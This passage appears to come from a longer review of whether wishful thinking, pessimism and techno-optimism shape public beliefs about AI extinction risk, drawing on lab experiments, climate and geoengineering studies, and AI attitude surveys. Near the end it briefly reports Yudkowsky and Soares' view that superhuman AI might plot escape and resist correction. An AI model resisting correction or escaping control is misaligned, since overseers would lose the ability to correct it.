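Perhaps *a* is close to zero for most people. Someone who thinks of extinction as remote and abstract feels little dread, and so has little to gain from denying it. That would fit the low level of daily worry that Rethink Priorities found in 2023. The assumption that people can believe whatever suits them as long as mistakes do them little harm could also be wrong. Engelmann and colleagues were able to test that assumption.

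### Electric shocks and lost money

In the first of five experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, 60 volunteers in Amsterdam each had one wrist connected to a machine that gave electric shocks. A striped pattern appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the volunteer had to say whether it leaned left or right. A pattern leaning in one of those directions meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. The researchers adjusted the shocks until each person rated the pain at 7 to 9 out of 10.

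The shock depended on the pattern, not the answer, so volunteers could not avoid it by answering falsely. Accurate answers could also win a cash prize, which gave volunteers a reason to report what they saw.

A wishful thinker tends to see the safe pattern, which makes him more accurate when the pattern is safe and less accurate when it is dangerous. The researchers therefore measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on dangerous patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. Scores could range from −100, for someone who always reported the dangerous pattern, to 100, for someone who always reported the safe one. Because the dangerous direction changed during the experiment, a person who merely liked to answer "left" would score about zero.

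The other four experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks. In the table, a positive gap means that people leaned towards seeing the outcome they wanted.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | What was at stake | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Say which way a pattern leans | An electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Say which way a pattern leans | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
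| 3 | 426 | Judge the overall lean of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, losses | 300 | Say which way a pattern leans | Losing £0.50 | about 14 |
| 5, gains | 300 | Say which way a pattern leans | Gaining £0.50 | about −5 |

Across the first four experiments, people recognised 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of dangerous ones. Since guessing would give 50%, the threat reduced their advantage over chance by almost a third. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on context and probably doesn't predict its size elsewhere.

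Carelessness caused by fear does not seem to explain why people were less accurate on dangerous patterns than on safe ones. If it did, they should have done best in rounds with nothing to lose, but their accuracy in those rounds fell between the two. The effect also did not depend on a mistaken belief that the answer controlled the outcome. The 81% of online participants who correctly said afterwards what had caused their losses showed a gap of 8.3 points, much like everyone else.

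People who had no idea what they had seen might also have picked the pleasanter answer without believing it. The first experiment gives some evidence against this, because the volunteers had to say how confident they were, and the prize rewarded honest replies. If they had known they were guessing, they should have reported 50% confidence, which would not have tilted their beliefs either way. Instead, the average probability they gave to having seen a dangerous pattern was 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%, so their beliefs did move, but only by about one and a half percentage points.

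### Ambiguity and the price of being wrong

Wishful thinking was stronger in all of the first four experiments when the evidence was made more ambiguous, meaning more open to different readings. In the experiment with shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest. It is easier to persuade yourself that a pattern leans the way you hope when it is nearly vertical than when it is strongly tilted the other way.

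Paying people to be accurate mostly failed to reduce wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize for a correct answer by up to 200 times, from £0.05 to £10. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but their wishful thinking did not fall in the first three experiments. In the second experiment, the bias cost each participant up to about £0.87, roughly what they could earn in ten minutes on the website that recruited them.

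The dot task was different because people had up to 40 seconds and could improve their accuracy by counting. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who always counted showed no clear sign of wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger prize reduced the bias. The money seems to have worked by getting them to collect better evidence, and it had no effect on people who couldn't or didn't do so.

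These results contradict the simple model in two ways. A larger penalty for mistakes should have reduced wishful thinking in every task, but it didn't. A worse possible outcome should also have increased self-deception. When the possible loss rose from £0.10 to £5, people reported more anxiety, but the gap grew by only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

Engelmann and colleagues propose an alternative in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a certain point but no further, and clearer evidence brings that point closer. This would explain part of the mismatch between the model and the polls. The horror of extinction wouldn't drive everyone's estimate to zero, because people can bend the evidence only so far, however much they want to. It can't be the whole explanation, though. The evidence about advanced AI is very ambiguous, partly because experts disagree, so people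 should have plenty of room to deceive themselves.

### Dread seems to matter more than hope

The fifth experiment described the same payments in two ways. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever a certain pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever a certain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. People facing losses were about 14 points more accurate on the patterns they wanted to see. People hoping for gains were about 5 points less accurate on those patterns, which is mild pessimism.

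Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some of the second group were hedging. A person who reports the disappointing pattern may at least win the accuracy prize if she is right. In line with this, the pessimism nearly disappeared among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. Those facing losses also reported more anxiety and less excitement than those hoping for gains.

If this carries over to AI, people who can't bear the thought of losing control of it may play down the danger, but hoping that AI will cure their illnesses won't lead people to do the same. Popular accounts of wishful thinking about technology are usually about the hopeful people. However, an extra £0.50 is much less to hope for than a cure. Someone whose child has an incurable disease may be desperate for what AI might do for medicine, and perhaps afraid of what will happen without it, which makes the outcome feel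 more like a loss than a gain.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper reporting an earlier version of the research, compared participants' wishful thinking in the laboratory tasks with how worried they said they were about a large, real danger, climate change. It found no significant relationship among 1,007 people. On the paper's figures, a 20-point difference in accuracy gap corresponds to a difference in climate worry of less than a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of only about a tenth of a point either way. The main text of the 2024 article omits this result.

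This counts against the idea that some people are wishful thinkers by nature and therefore stay calm about everything frightening. Individuals did differ consistently in the tasks, since those who showed a large gap in one half of the trials tended to show one in the other half, but this trait didn't predict worry about the climate. Wishful thinking may have reduced worry while anxiety raised it, because more anxious people tended to show slightly more wishful thinking in the tasks and probably worry more about the climate to begin with. Worry is also different from a belief about how likely something is, and it doesn't depend on identifying something in 150 milliseconds, as the tasks did.

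### Predictions and probabilities

Earlier research had found much less. In 2009, Krizan and Windschitl reported on their search for experiments in which researchers changed what people wanted and then asked them to forecast something they couldn't control. They found only 30, which they thought surprisingly few for such a popular idea.

Most of these experiments used a deck of cards. The researcher told people what proportion of the cards were marked and whether drawing a marked card would win or lose them money or points, then asked them to predict whether the next card would be marked. Marks tried this with children in 1951, using a deck in which 10% were picture cards. Nearly half expected to draw a picture card when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point. Irwin found a smaller effect in university students two years later. Across all the decks, they predicted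 a marked card 61% of the time when it would win them points and 48% of the time when it would lose them points.

In 2007, Krizan and Windschitl combined the results in a meta-analysis, which pools many studies to estimate an overall effect. For yes-or-no predictions about chance events, they found an odds ratio of 2.26. For example, if half of a group predicted a marked card when it would cost them money, about 69% would predict one when it would pay them. The effect was moderately large and consistent across studies.

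People who wanted a marked card were more likely to say that one was coming, but they didn't rate it as more probable. Across nine samples in which people gave a probability instead of a yes or no, the average difference was 0.01, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small.

An obvious explanation is that the researcher had already told them the answer. Anyone who knows that half the cards are marked can say "50%" without thinking. But a yes-or-no prediction forces a choice, and someone with no other basis for choosing may as well pick the pleasant option. The effect was in fact largest for decks with equal numbers of marked and unmarked cards, although the differences between decks could have been due to chance.

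Later experiments support the idea of biased guessing. Krizan and Windschitl describe research with colleagues in which people predicted the correct answers to trivia questions after learning which answers would pay them. Their wishes had almost no effect unless the questions were so hard that both answers seemed equally plausible. If wishes changed how people weighed the evidence, they should have affected the easier questions as well.

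Forecasts about competitions and markets, where nobody knows the odds, are the most similar to forecasts about AI. Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on such forecasts. Participants estimated probabilities in all seven, and four showed a significant effect of wishes on those estimates. The average effect was small, at 0.20, and the results were inconsistent across experiments.

In one experiment, Bar-Hillel and Budescu asked people to imagine holding shares in one of two firms competing for a contract. The imaginary shares made no difference to their forecasts. In another experiment, a real lottery ticket that depended on the outcome slightly raised people's estimates. Klein offered people $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimating game. They became more optimistic about that contestant only if they had first seen evidence from an opening round, apparently because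 it gave them something to interpret in their favour.

A wish can even make people more pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl ran an experiment in which participants would earn more if a teammate won a trivia contest. Participants were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have thought so much about the teammate that they forgot the opponent would also find fast food easy and baroque music hard. Someone who badly wants AI researchers to keep AI under control might likewise dwell on how hard the problem looks and become more worried.

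Engelmann and colleagues think earlier experiments found little wishful thinking because nearly all of them offered gains. That doesn't fit the card experiments very well, since many of them also involved losses and still found no effect on probabilities. A better explanation may be that card players know the odds, whereas people looking at a blurry pattern have to form their own impression. People thinking about AI must do the same, so the lack of an effect on probabilities in card games is only weak evidence that wishes don't affect estimates of AI risk.

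### Do people discount bad news?

People may also become too optimistic gradually, by accepting good news and ignoring bad news. Sharot and colleagues (2011) reported this pattern for events in people's own lives. If people treat news about AI the same way, they could end up calm even when reassuring and alarming reports are equally common and equally sound.

Critics doubt that the pattern shows a bias. Engelmann and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022) argue that ordinary Bayesian updating, the mathematically correct way of revising a probability, could produce the same results. Burton and colleagues also found the same lopsided pattern for events that were neither good nor bad, where people had no reason to prefer one outcome.

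A perfectly rational person can seem to discount bad news. Suppose a woman lives healthily and correctly believes that this halves her odds of getting a certain disease compared with the average person. If she thinks the average risk is 10%, she puts her own at 5.3%. When a doctor tells her the average is really 20%, she raises her own estimate to 11.1%, an increase of 5.8 points. If she had instead thought the average was 30%, she would have put her own risk at 17.6%, and the doctor's figure would have lowered it to 11.1%, a decrease of 6.5 points. She was wrong about the average by ten points in both cases, yet she revised her estimate more after the good news. A psychologist who compared the two changes might conclude that she was deceiving herself.

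The dispute leaves gradual optimism about AI possible but unproven. Researchers who tell people what experts think of the risk, and then check whether alarming figures move them less than reassuring ones, will face the same difficulty of working out how far a rational person should have moved in each direction. Sharot and colleagues also did not vary people's wishes at random, as Engelmann and colleagues point out, so even a real difference in updating could have a cause other than those wishes.

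### Expecting the worst

Defensive pessimism, the habit of expecting the worst so as not to be disappointed, works against wishful thinking. Psychologists measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I often start out expecting the worst, even though I will probably do OK". In the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people who scored high on this questionnaire tended to show less wishful thinking. The relationship was weak and became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded participants who found the instructions difficult. Some participants had the opposite bias and tended to see the dangerous pattern.

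Other studies have found people bracing themselves for bad news. Krizan and Windschitl cite research by Shepperd and colleagues in which students who were short of money rated their chances of getting an extra bill from their university higher than richer students did. People also become more pessimistic as they get closer to learning an outcome.

In the worked example, pessimism of this sort offsets some of the benefit of a comforting belief. If being prepared for the disaster is worth 0.04 to the woman for each unit of *q*, the net benefit of lowering *q* falls from 0.10 to 0.06. With *c* at 1, she then believes the probability is 0.17 instead of 0.15. If being prepared were worth more to her than relief from dread, she would overestimate the danger.

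Defensive pessimism could therefore help explain why so many people say they are worried about AI. It makes most sense for harms that people would live through, such as losing a job, because expecting the harm may make it less disappointing. Pessimism offers no such benefit for human extinction, but people who habitually expect the worst probably do so there too. If bracing for disappointment does affect beliefs about AI, its effect should grow as advanced AI seems closer, so some of the recent rise in alarm could reflect self-protection as well as new evidence.

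### From the laboratory to AI

None of these experiments included questions about AI, so applying them to it is an extrapolation. The situation with AI resembles the experiments in that the evidence is ambiguous, which made wishful thinking stronger in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, and ordinary people have almost no control over the outcome. The lack of control may matter, because people who can do something about a danger have more reason to assess it accurately. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that future experiments test whether a chance to prevent the shock or loss reduces wishful thinking.

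A volunteer in Amsterdam knew that a shock might come within eight seconds and had already felt one. Few people feel comparable dread about a machine that might exist in twenty years, and without dread they have no reason to deceive themselves. But a distant danger may also do little to restrain self-deception. Krizan and Windschitl describe research by Gilovich and colleagues in which people became less overconfident about how well they would do at a task as the task drew nearer.

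The experiments may also underestimate wishful thinking because people have years to make up their minds about AI. Someone who has just seen a striped pattern can't look for a second opinion, but someone frightened of AI can read only the sceptics, or look for mistakes only in the alarming articles. In a study by Ditto and Lopez, which Krizan and Windschitl cite, people took a test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the deficiency was bad for them waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test and thought it less accurate than those who believed the deficiency was harmless. Such selective doubt could add up over many articles and conversations, though Krizan and Windschitl caution that hardly anyone had tested whether it changes forecasts.

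If the card experiments are a guide, wishes will affect answers to "Will AI cause human extinction?" more than answers to "What is the percentage chance that it will?" Many surveys of AI risk ask for a percentage or a graded likelihood, so a wish might have little effect on the results. When Engelmann and colleagues did find an effect on stated probabilities, it was only about one and a half points. An effect that small would hardly explain why one person is terrified of AI and another isn't worried at all, though the effect on beliefs about AI could be larger.

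A direct test would have to change how much people dread an AI outcome without telling them anything about how likely it is. Researchers could give a random half of the participants a vivid description of losing control of AI, and the other half a dry description with the same facts. Wishful thinking should lower the first group's estimates of how likely this is. But as Krizan and Windschitl note, imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, so the two effects might cancel out.

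Researchers could avoid that problem by using money. They could give each participant £10 and tell half of them that they will lose it if a new AI system misbehaves in a safety test next month, and the other half that they will lose it if the system behaves. Both groups would read the same evidence, predict whether the system will misbehave, and estimate the probability. If wishes affect beliefs about AI, the people who lose money when the system misbehaves should think misbehaviour less likely than the others do. The fear of losing £10 is still a poor substitute for the fear of death, and the result would concern only a small event in the near future.

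## Optimism about technology and the sense of danger

Technological optimism is the expectation that technology will do more good than harm and will solve the problems it creates. It could keep people calm about AI because they may expect engineers to find a fix before the danger becomes serious. They may also feel so good about the benefits that the risks look smaller, a tendency psychologists call the affect heuristic. Or they may feel they have little control over events and take comfort in believing that humanity is making progress.

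People can expect AI's dangers to be fixed without engaging in wishful thinking. A woman who knows how much safer flying has become may infer that engineers will make AI safer too, even if she dislikes AI. The affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a risk by how they feel about its source, can make them overrate a danger as easily as underrate it. Taking comfort in progress comes closest to wishful thinking, since people then hold the belief partly because it makes them feel better.

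The three explanations predict different things. People who are counting on a fix should start to worry when they hear that safety research is going badly. People who rely on the affect heuristic should think AI is less likely to escape human control after hearing that it can spot tumours, although the two have little to do with each other. If people are looking for comfort, those who feel most powerless should have the most faith in technology.

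### Faith in science and green behaviour

Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Meijers and Rutjens (2014), in *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour*, tested whether faith in science makes people do less for the environment. They reasoned that people want the world to seem orderly, and that those who think science has everything under control feel less need to restore order by acting themselves.

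Rutjens (2012) had already described the four experiments in detail in *Start making sense*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. In three of them, students read one of two invented newspaper articles. The hopeful article said that treatments for HIV and cancer were improving and that electric cars and floating cities would help with climate change. The doubtful article said that progress was often too slow for urgent problems and that electric cars still needed energy. In the other experiment, students unscrambled sentences containing words about order or disorder. The table gives the results from the thesis.

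| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Hopeful article, or words about order | Doubtful article, or words about disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Feeling that life is random (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| 2 | 106 | Green attitudes and intentions (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 5.35 |
| 3 | 41 | Green attitudes and intentions (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.95 |
| 3 | 41 | Organic products chosen, out of six | 1.95 | 3.10 |
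| 4 | 84 in total | Share of the time a factory runs its pollution filters | 70% | 83% |
| 4, after recalling a time of full control | 84 in total | Share of the time a factory runs its pollution filters | 76% | 72% |

In the fourth experiment, students imagined managing a polluting factory and decided how often to run its expensive filters. Those who had read the hopeful article chose to run them less often, unless they had first described a recent event over which they had full control. This favours the explanation that the article met a need for order. If readers had relaxed because they expected science to solve the problem, remembering a time when they were in control shouldn't have made any difference.

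The evidence is fragile, though. The samples were small and consisted mostly of young women, and several results barely passed or barely missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The hopeful article also hardly changed what people believed about science. In the first experiment, its readers rated science's ability to solve climate problems at 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.85 for readers of the doubtful article. It would be surprising if such a small difference in belief had a large effect on behaviour. And because no group read a neutral article, we can't tell whether hope made people do less or doubt made them do more.

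Nobody seems to have published an exact replication. The closest test is *Good news about good news*, a preregistered survey experiment. The researchers showed Americans factual reports of progress on climate change and found no average effect on worry, willingness to pay more tax or willingness to donate to a climate charity, and no effect within the subgroups they examined. Real climate news differs from an invented article about science in general, but it is closer to what people actually read.

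Surveys find that technological optimists do less about the climate. The preprint *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* uses answers from 23,395 people in the Netherlands. It estimates that believing technology alone can deal with climate change makes people 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their household income to the cause. Another preprint, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, covers 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who expected technology to largely solve the problems caused by climate change were 28% less likely to take part in civic action on climate and 20% less likely to make big lifestyle changes.

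In both surveys, reluctance could be causing the optimism about technology, rather than the other way round. A person who doesn't want to give up flying has a reason to believe that someone will invent a clean aeroplane. The Dutch estimate comes from a causal model, but the model can adjust only for what the survey measured, and its result depends on an assumption about which way the influence runs. If reluctance produces the optimism, then the optimism is partly an excuse, and talking people out of it would not make them more willing to pay.

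### Climate engineering as a test case

Solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, allows a cleaner test of whether a possible fix makes people complacent. Critics fear that people who hear scientists might be able to cool the planet may stop caring about emissions, much as insured people tend to take less care. Economists call this tendency moral hazard.

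Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran the most careful experiment on this, with 2,284 Americans. They advertised it as a study of current topics so that it would not attract only people with strong views on the climate. Everyone read short texts about abortion and gene editing. A third text covered climate change and solar geoengineering for one group, climate change and ordinary ways of cutting emissions for a second, and racism for the rest. They needed the second group because reading about climate change might itself affect people's behaviour.

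Participants earned money by answering questions about the texts and could give some of it to climate charities. They could also click on links to climate petitions, and they said whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these measures. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests and concluded that the data ruled out an effect large enough to matter. The sums were at most £0.45 per person, so the donations are weak evidence of what people would do if they had to make real sacrifices.

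Earlier studies had produced conflicting results, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that reading about climate engineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, with effects that depended on how the text described it. Cherry and colleagues found in 2021 that it increased support for a carbon tax, and Merk and colleagues found that it made Germans more willing to invest in cutting emissions. Fairbrother found no effect. In a climate disaster game that Andrews and colleagues ran, players acting as policymakers somewhat expected the citizens to make less effort, but the citizens didn't.

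News of a drastic remedy may frighten people as well as reassure them. Someone who learns that scientists are seriously thinking about dimming the sun may conclude that the climate is in worse shape than they thought. The same could happen with AI. People who hear that researchers are working on ways to keep advanced AI under control may conclude that a solution is coming, but they also learn that the problem is unsolved. Judging by the climate evidence, the average effect would be close to zero. But people's opinions about AI are less settled than their opinions about the climate, so a hopeful message might change them more.

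### Comfort from belief in progress

The idea that people believe in progress because it comforts them comes from research on control. According to compensatory control theory, people who can't control their own lives look for reassurance that something else is in charge, such as God or the government. Rutjens and two colleagues proposed that faith in human progress serves the same purpose for people who aren't religious, because it lets them believe that things will be under control eventually. They tested this in four studies, published in 2010.

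In one study, 36 students each recalled an event and then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had recalled an event they couldn't control, such as a computer failure, rated the essay's author 4.42 out of 9 on average, compared with 5.63 among those who had recalled an event they could control. Another study, with 155 students, tested whether a lack of control simply made people harsher in general. Students who had just given three reasons why the future is uncontrollable were harsher on the author of the essay against progress (4.06, compared with 5.01) but not on the author of an equally critical essay about Dutch railways.

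Another study compared 25 students on a flight with 18 on a university campus. The passengers felt less in control and believed more in progress (4.13 against 3.41 on a seven-point scale). The students were not randomly assigned to fly, so those who could afford to may have been more hopeful to begin with. In the last study, 43 students drew lines on a graph to show how they expected technology and morality to develop. The lines could rise by about 18 millimetres. Students who felt out of control drew technological progress up to 2100 as a rise of 17.8 millimetres, and the others drew 14.1. The gap for moral progress was wider, at 6.8 millimetres against 1.1.

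A related experiment in *Things will get better* (2009) found that reminding people of their own death made them disagree more with an essay against progress. This effect would give people who fear an AI catastrophe a motive to think well of technology, even though it is what they fear.

A large replication casts doubt on the theory behind these studies. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) repeated a well-known experiment in which threatening people's sense of control had strengthened their belief in a controlling God. The team, which included one of the original researchers, tested 829 participants in the Netherlands and the United States and found moderate to strong evidence that the threat had no effect. They did not test belief in progress, which might respond differently, but the experiments on progress used similar methods with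 far fewer people.

Belief in progress may also be too rare to calm many people. *Are Progressives in Denial About Progress?* draws on a large survey in which people across political and demographic groups tended to see trends as worse than they really were. Most people are powerless over AI, so if feeling powerless reliably gave people faith in technology, the 2026 polls should have found more enthusiasm. Those polls can't rule out, though, that people would have been even more alarmed without that faith.

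### When benefits make risks look smaller

The benefits and risks of technologies often go together. Surgery and nuclear power are useful but can go badly wrong, and few people would bother with a technology that was dangerous and useless. Yet people who think a technology is very beneficial tend to think it is not very risky. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, suggested that people base both judgments on their overall feeling about the technology. They found that the link between high perceived benefit and low perceived risk became stronger when people had to answer quickly, as you'd expect if people rely more on feelings when they have less time to think.

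They also tried to change people's judgments of risk by changing their judgments of benefit, and vice versa. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a text about each technology that described either its risks or its benefits as high or low, and rated it again.

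Texts about risk changed people's opinions of the benefits. Benefit ratings fell by 1.01 points on average when people read that the risks were high, and rose by 0.74 when they read that the risks were low. Reading that the benefits were high lowered risk ratings by 0.62 points, but reading that the benefits were low did not raise them, and they fell slightly, by 0.14.

The 0.62 figure is the most relevant to optimism about AI. Praising a technology did make people think it was safer, and unlike the research on control, this finding held up in a large sample. The effect was modest, though. Someone who had rated the risk of nuclear power at 6 would typically have rated it between 5 and 6 after reading about its advantages. But reading a single text is little exposure compared with years of using an AI system that writes your letters and helps your children with their homework.

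The role of feelings is less certain. Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their experiment nor the original measured whether feelings produced the change. People may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". If so, one answer would change with the other even if people thought an accident was just as likely as before. A person who loves ChatGPT might then call AI "not very risky" and still give the same probability of extinction as everyone else.

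### Hopes and fears about AI

Verasight's *About a quarter of Americans think technology can solve all of humanity's problems* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 adults in May. In the survey, 27% agreed that "there is a technological solution to all of humanity's problems", including 7% who definitely agreed, while 47% disagreed and 26% neither agreed nor disagreed. The statement is extreme, so someone who rejects it because they doubt that technology can cure loneliness or end wars may still expect engineers to make AI safe.

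Thinking well of AI doesn't seem to make people want less control over it. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021 about AI in general and six uses of it, including medical diagnosis, policing and weapons. They then fitted a structural equation model, in which researchers choose which variables may influence which and then estimate how strong each influence is. In their model, values such as individualism and scepticism about technology affect how much people expect to gain from AI. Those values and expected gains both affect whether people support using AI and whether they support governing it.

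People in the survey who saw more benefit in AI were more in favour of using it, but perceived benefit did not affect their views on governing it. If hopes for AI made people feel safe, hopeful people would probably see less need for rules. But the survey did not measure fear of extinction, and it took place before ChatGPT existed. The model is also built on the assumption that seeing benefits makes people support AI, when some may support AI first and see the benefits afterwards.

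*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues in which 1,100 Germans each rated 15 short scenarios, from a pool of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Unsurprisingly, perceived benefit and risk together accounted for over 96% of the variation in the overall verdicts. It is more interesting that benefit was the best predictor, even though people on average thought the risks were greater than the benefits.

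The scenarios' rated likelihood had little or no correlation with their rated benefit or risk, whereas wishful thinking should have made the pleasant ones seem more likely than the unpleasant ones. People thought it likely, for instance, that criminals would misuse AI, and unlikely that AI would help people have better relationships. This is some of the best evidence that wishes don't dominate the public's expectations of AI. It isn't conclusive, because the unpleasant scenarios may really be more probable, and a modest amount of wishful thinking could have lowered their ratings to the level of the rest.

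In October 2022, Julie George of Stanford University and her colleagues surveyed 1,008 Americans about AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. DailyAI reports that many respondents supported technologies they did not trust, partly because they hoped later versions would be more trustworthy. Fear of missing out and the belief that the benefits outweighed the risks also played a part. This hope resembles technological optimism as a reason for not worrying, but the respondents still saw the fault and were willing to tolerate it for the time being.

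Hope and fear therefore often occur in the same person. Brauner's participants liked some scenarios that they also considered risky. An oncologist may be delighted with a program that reads scans and also think that its successors could kill everyone. If asked about AI, she will probably say she is in favour of it, and a survey that puts favourable and worried people at opposite ends of one scale will misclassify her. To find out whether optimism makes anyone calmer, researchers need to ask separate questions about the benefits, the risks and the chance of disaster.

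### The argument from track record

People who aren't worried about AI sometimes point out that earlier fears about technology mostly proved exaggerated. In the 1970s, some biologists feared that splicing genes would create new plagues, but gene splicing led to cheap insulin instead. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but new varieties of wheat and rice helped farmers grow far more food.

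Earlier false alarms about technology don't prove that this fear is wrong too, but they are arguably a reason to put less trust in persuasive arguments for disaster. Intelligent people had plausible reasons to expect those earlier disasters, including reasons why this time was different, and they were usually wrong. They tended to overlook the many small corrections people make once a technology is in use and starts to cause trouble. Someone who finds the case for an AI catastrophe convincing would probably have found some of the earlier cases convincing too.

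How low a probability this justifies depends on what you count. A simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something has failed to happen in all of *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(*n* + 2)

provided that you began by treating every possible rate as equally likely. If a hundred feared technologies have come and gone without killing everyone, the chance for AI is 1 in 102, or about 1%. If only twenty of them are comparable, it is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If you count only technologies that could conceivably have killed most of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered germs, there may be three, and the formula gives 20%. The starting assumption is too gloomy for most purposes, since nobody thinks a new toaster has an even chance of ending the world. But the exercise shows how little a short record can prove, and a 1% chance of losing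 eight billion people would still be an excellent reason to worry.

Opponents say that AI has no real precedents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe themselves as more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies. They make an exception for AI that is smarter than people, because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build even more powerful technology. A defender of the track record can answer that every new technology is unique in some respect, and that nuclear weapons were unprecedented too. This seems right, but the differences that Yudkowsky and Soares name are relevant, because people have corrected earlier technologies by trial and error, and that would be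 much harder with a machine that resisted correction.

The track record also suffers from survivorship bias. Nobody can look back on a technology that killed everyone, so the record would contain no extinctions however dangerous technology was. If each of ten past inventions had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, there would still have been a 35% chance that humanity survived all ten and saw a perfect record. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors should discount their own survival. Defenders of the track record have a good reply: lesser catastrophes leave plenty of witnesses. If inventions had often come close to killing everyone, some of them should have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has. This reply is weaker for AI if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, an AI able to take over would leave few survivors.

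People also remember past fears selectively. They laugh at the ones that came to nothing and forget the ones that came true, because those led to regulations that now seem ordinary. Public health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but companies kept selling it for decades while it poisoned children. Asbestos had a similar history. A fair count of past warnings would include the cases in which people worried too little.

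The most awkward objection is that many technologies turned out safe because somebody worried about them. Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions the following year. After chemists raised the alarm, governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years fixing computers that couldn't handle the new date. But worry sometimes gets credit it doesn't deserve. Sceptics about the year 2000 repairs point out that countries which did much less also had few failures. The biologists, too, later relaxed many of their rules because the plagues they feared did not appear.

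If technology's record is good because people reacted to warnings, it can't justify ignoring the next warning. It does support confidence that people will deal with the danger if enough of them take it seriously. A person can reasonably say, "Others are worried about this and they'll probably sort it out", but that is a form of trust in specialists, and it would fail if everyone reasoned the same way.

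### Accusations of wishful thinking

Both sides in the AI debate accuse each other of believing what suits them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimists to someone who predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. You could invent hundreds of stories in which this happens, but each would be wishful thinking, because the outcome is so specific and nothing is steering the world towards it. They think a future in which superintelligent AI is good for people is similarly specific, since AI could pursue a vast number of goals, most of which leave no room for us.

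Whether optimism is reasonable depends largely on whether anything is steering towards the good outcome. A whale breeder with enough time, money and purple dye could make the strange prediction come true. Optimists about AI say that developers are like the breeder, because they train their systems to be helpful and throw away the ones that aren't. If Anyone Builds It replies that current methods give people very little ability to choose what an AI ends up pursuing. Accusing the optimists of wishful thinking doesn't help settle this disagreement, because whether they are right depends on how well training works and not on what they wish.

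Sceptics say that worriers have motives too. A young programmer with a good salary and an interesting job may still want to feel cosmically important, and the thought that his work could save the human race gives him that feeling. Worriers may also have misled themselves with words, since a program that "wants" or "decides" something sounds much more like a potential enemy than one that calculates an output. AI companies may not mind if people think their products are powerful enough to be terrifying.

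Most of these suspicions could be true and we still wouldn't know whether AI is dangerous. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A hypochondriac can have cancer, and someone who buys a lottery ticket out of wishful thinking can win.

A motive matters when you have only someone's word to go on. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and its chief engineer tells you that it's safe. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was safe and 30% of the time when it was dangerous, his statement should lower your estimate to about 8%. If he would say so 90% of the time in either case, because his bonus depends on it, your estimate should stay at 20%. His motive is not a reason to go above 20%, though people sometimes do when they discover one. If he shows you his test results, you can check them, so his bonus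 matters much less.

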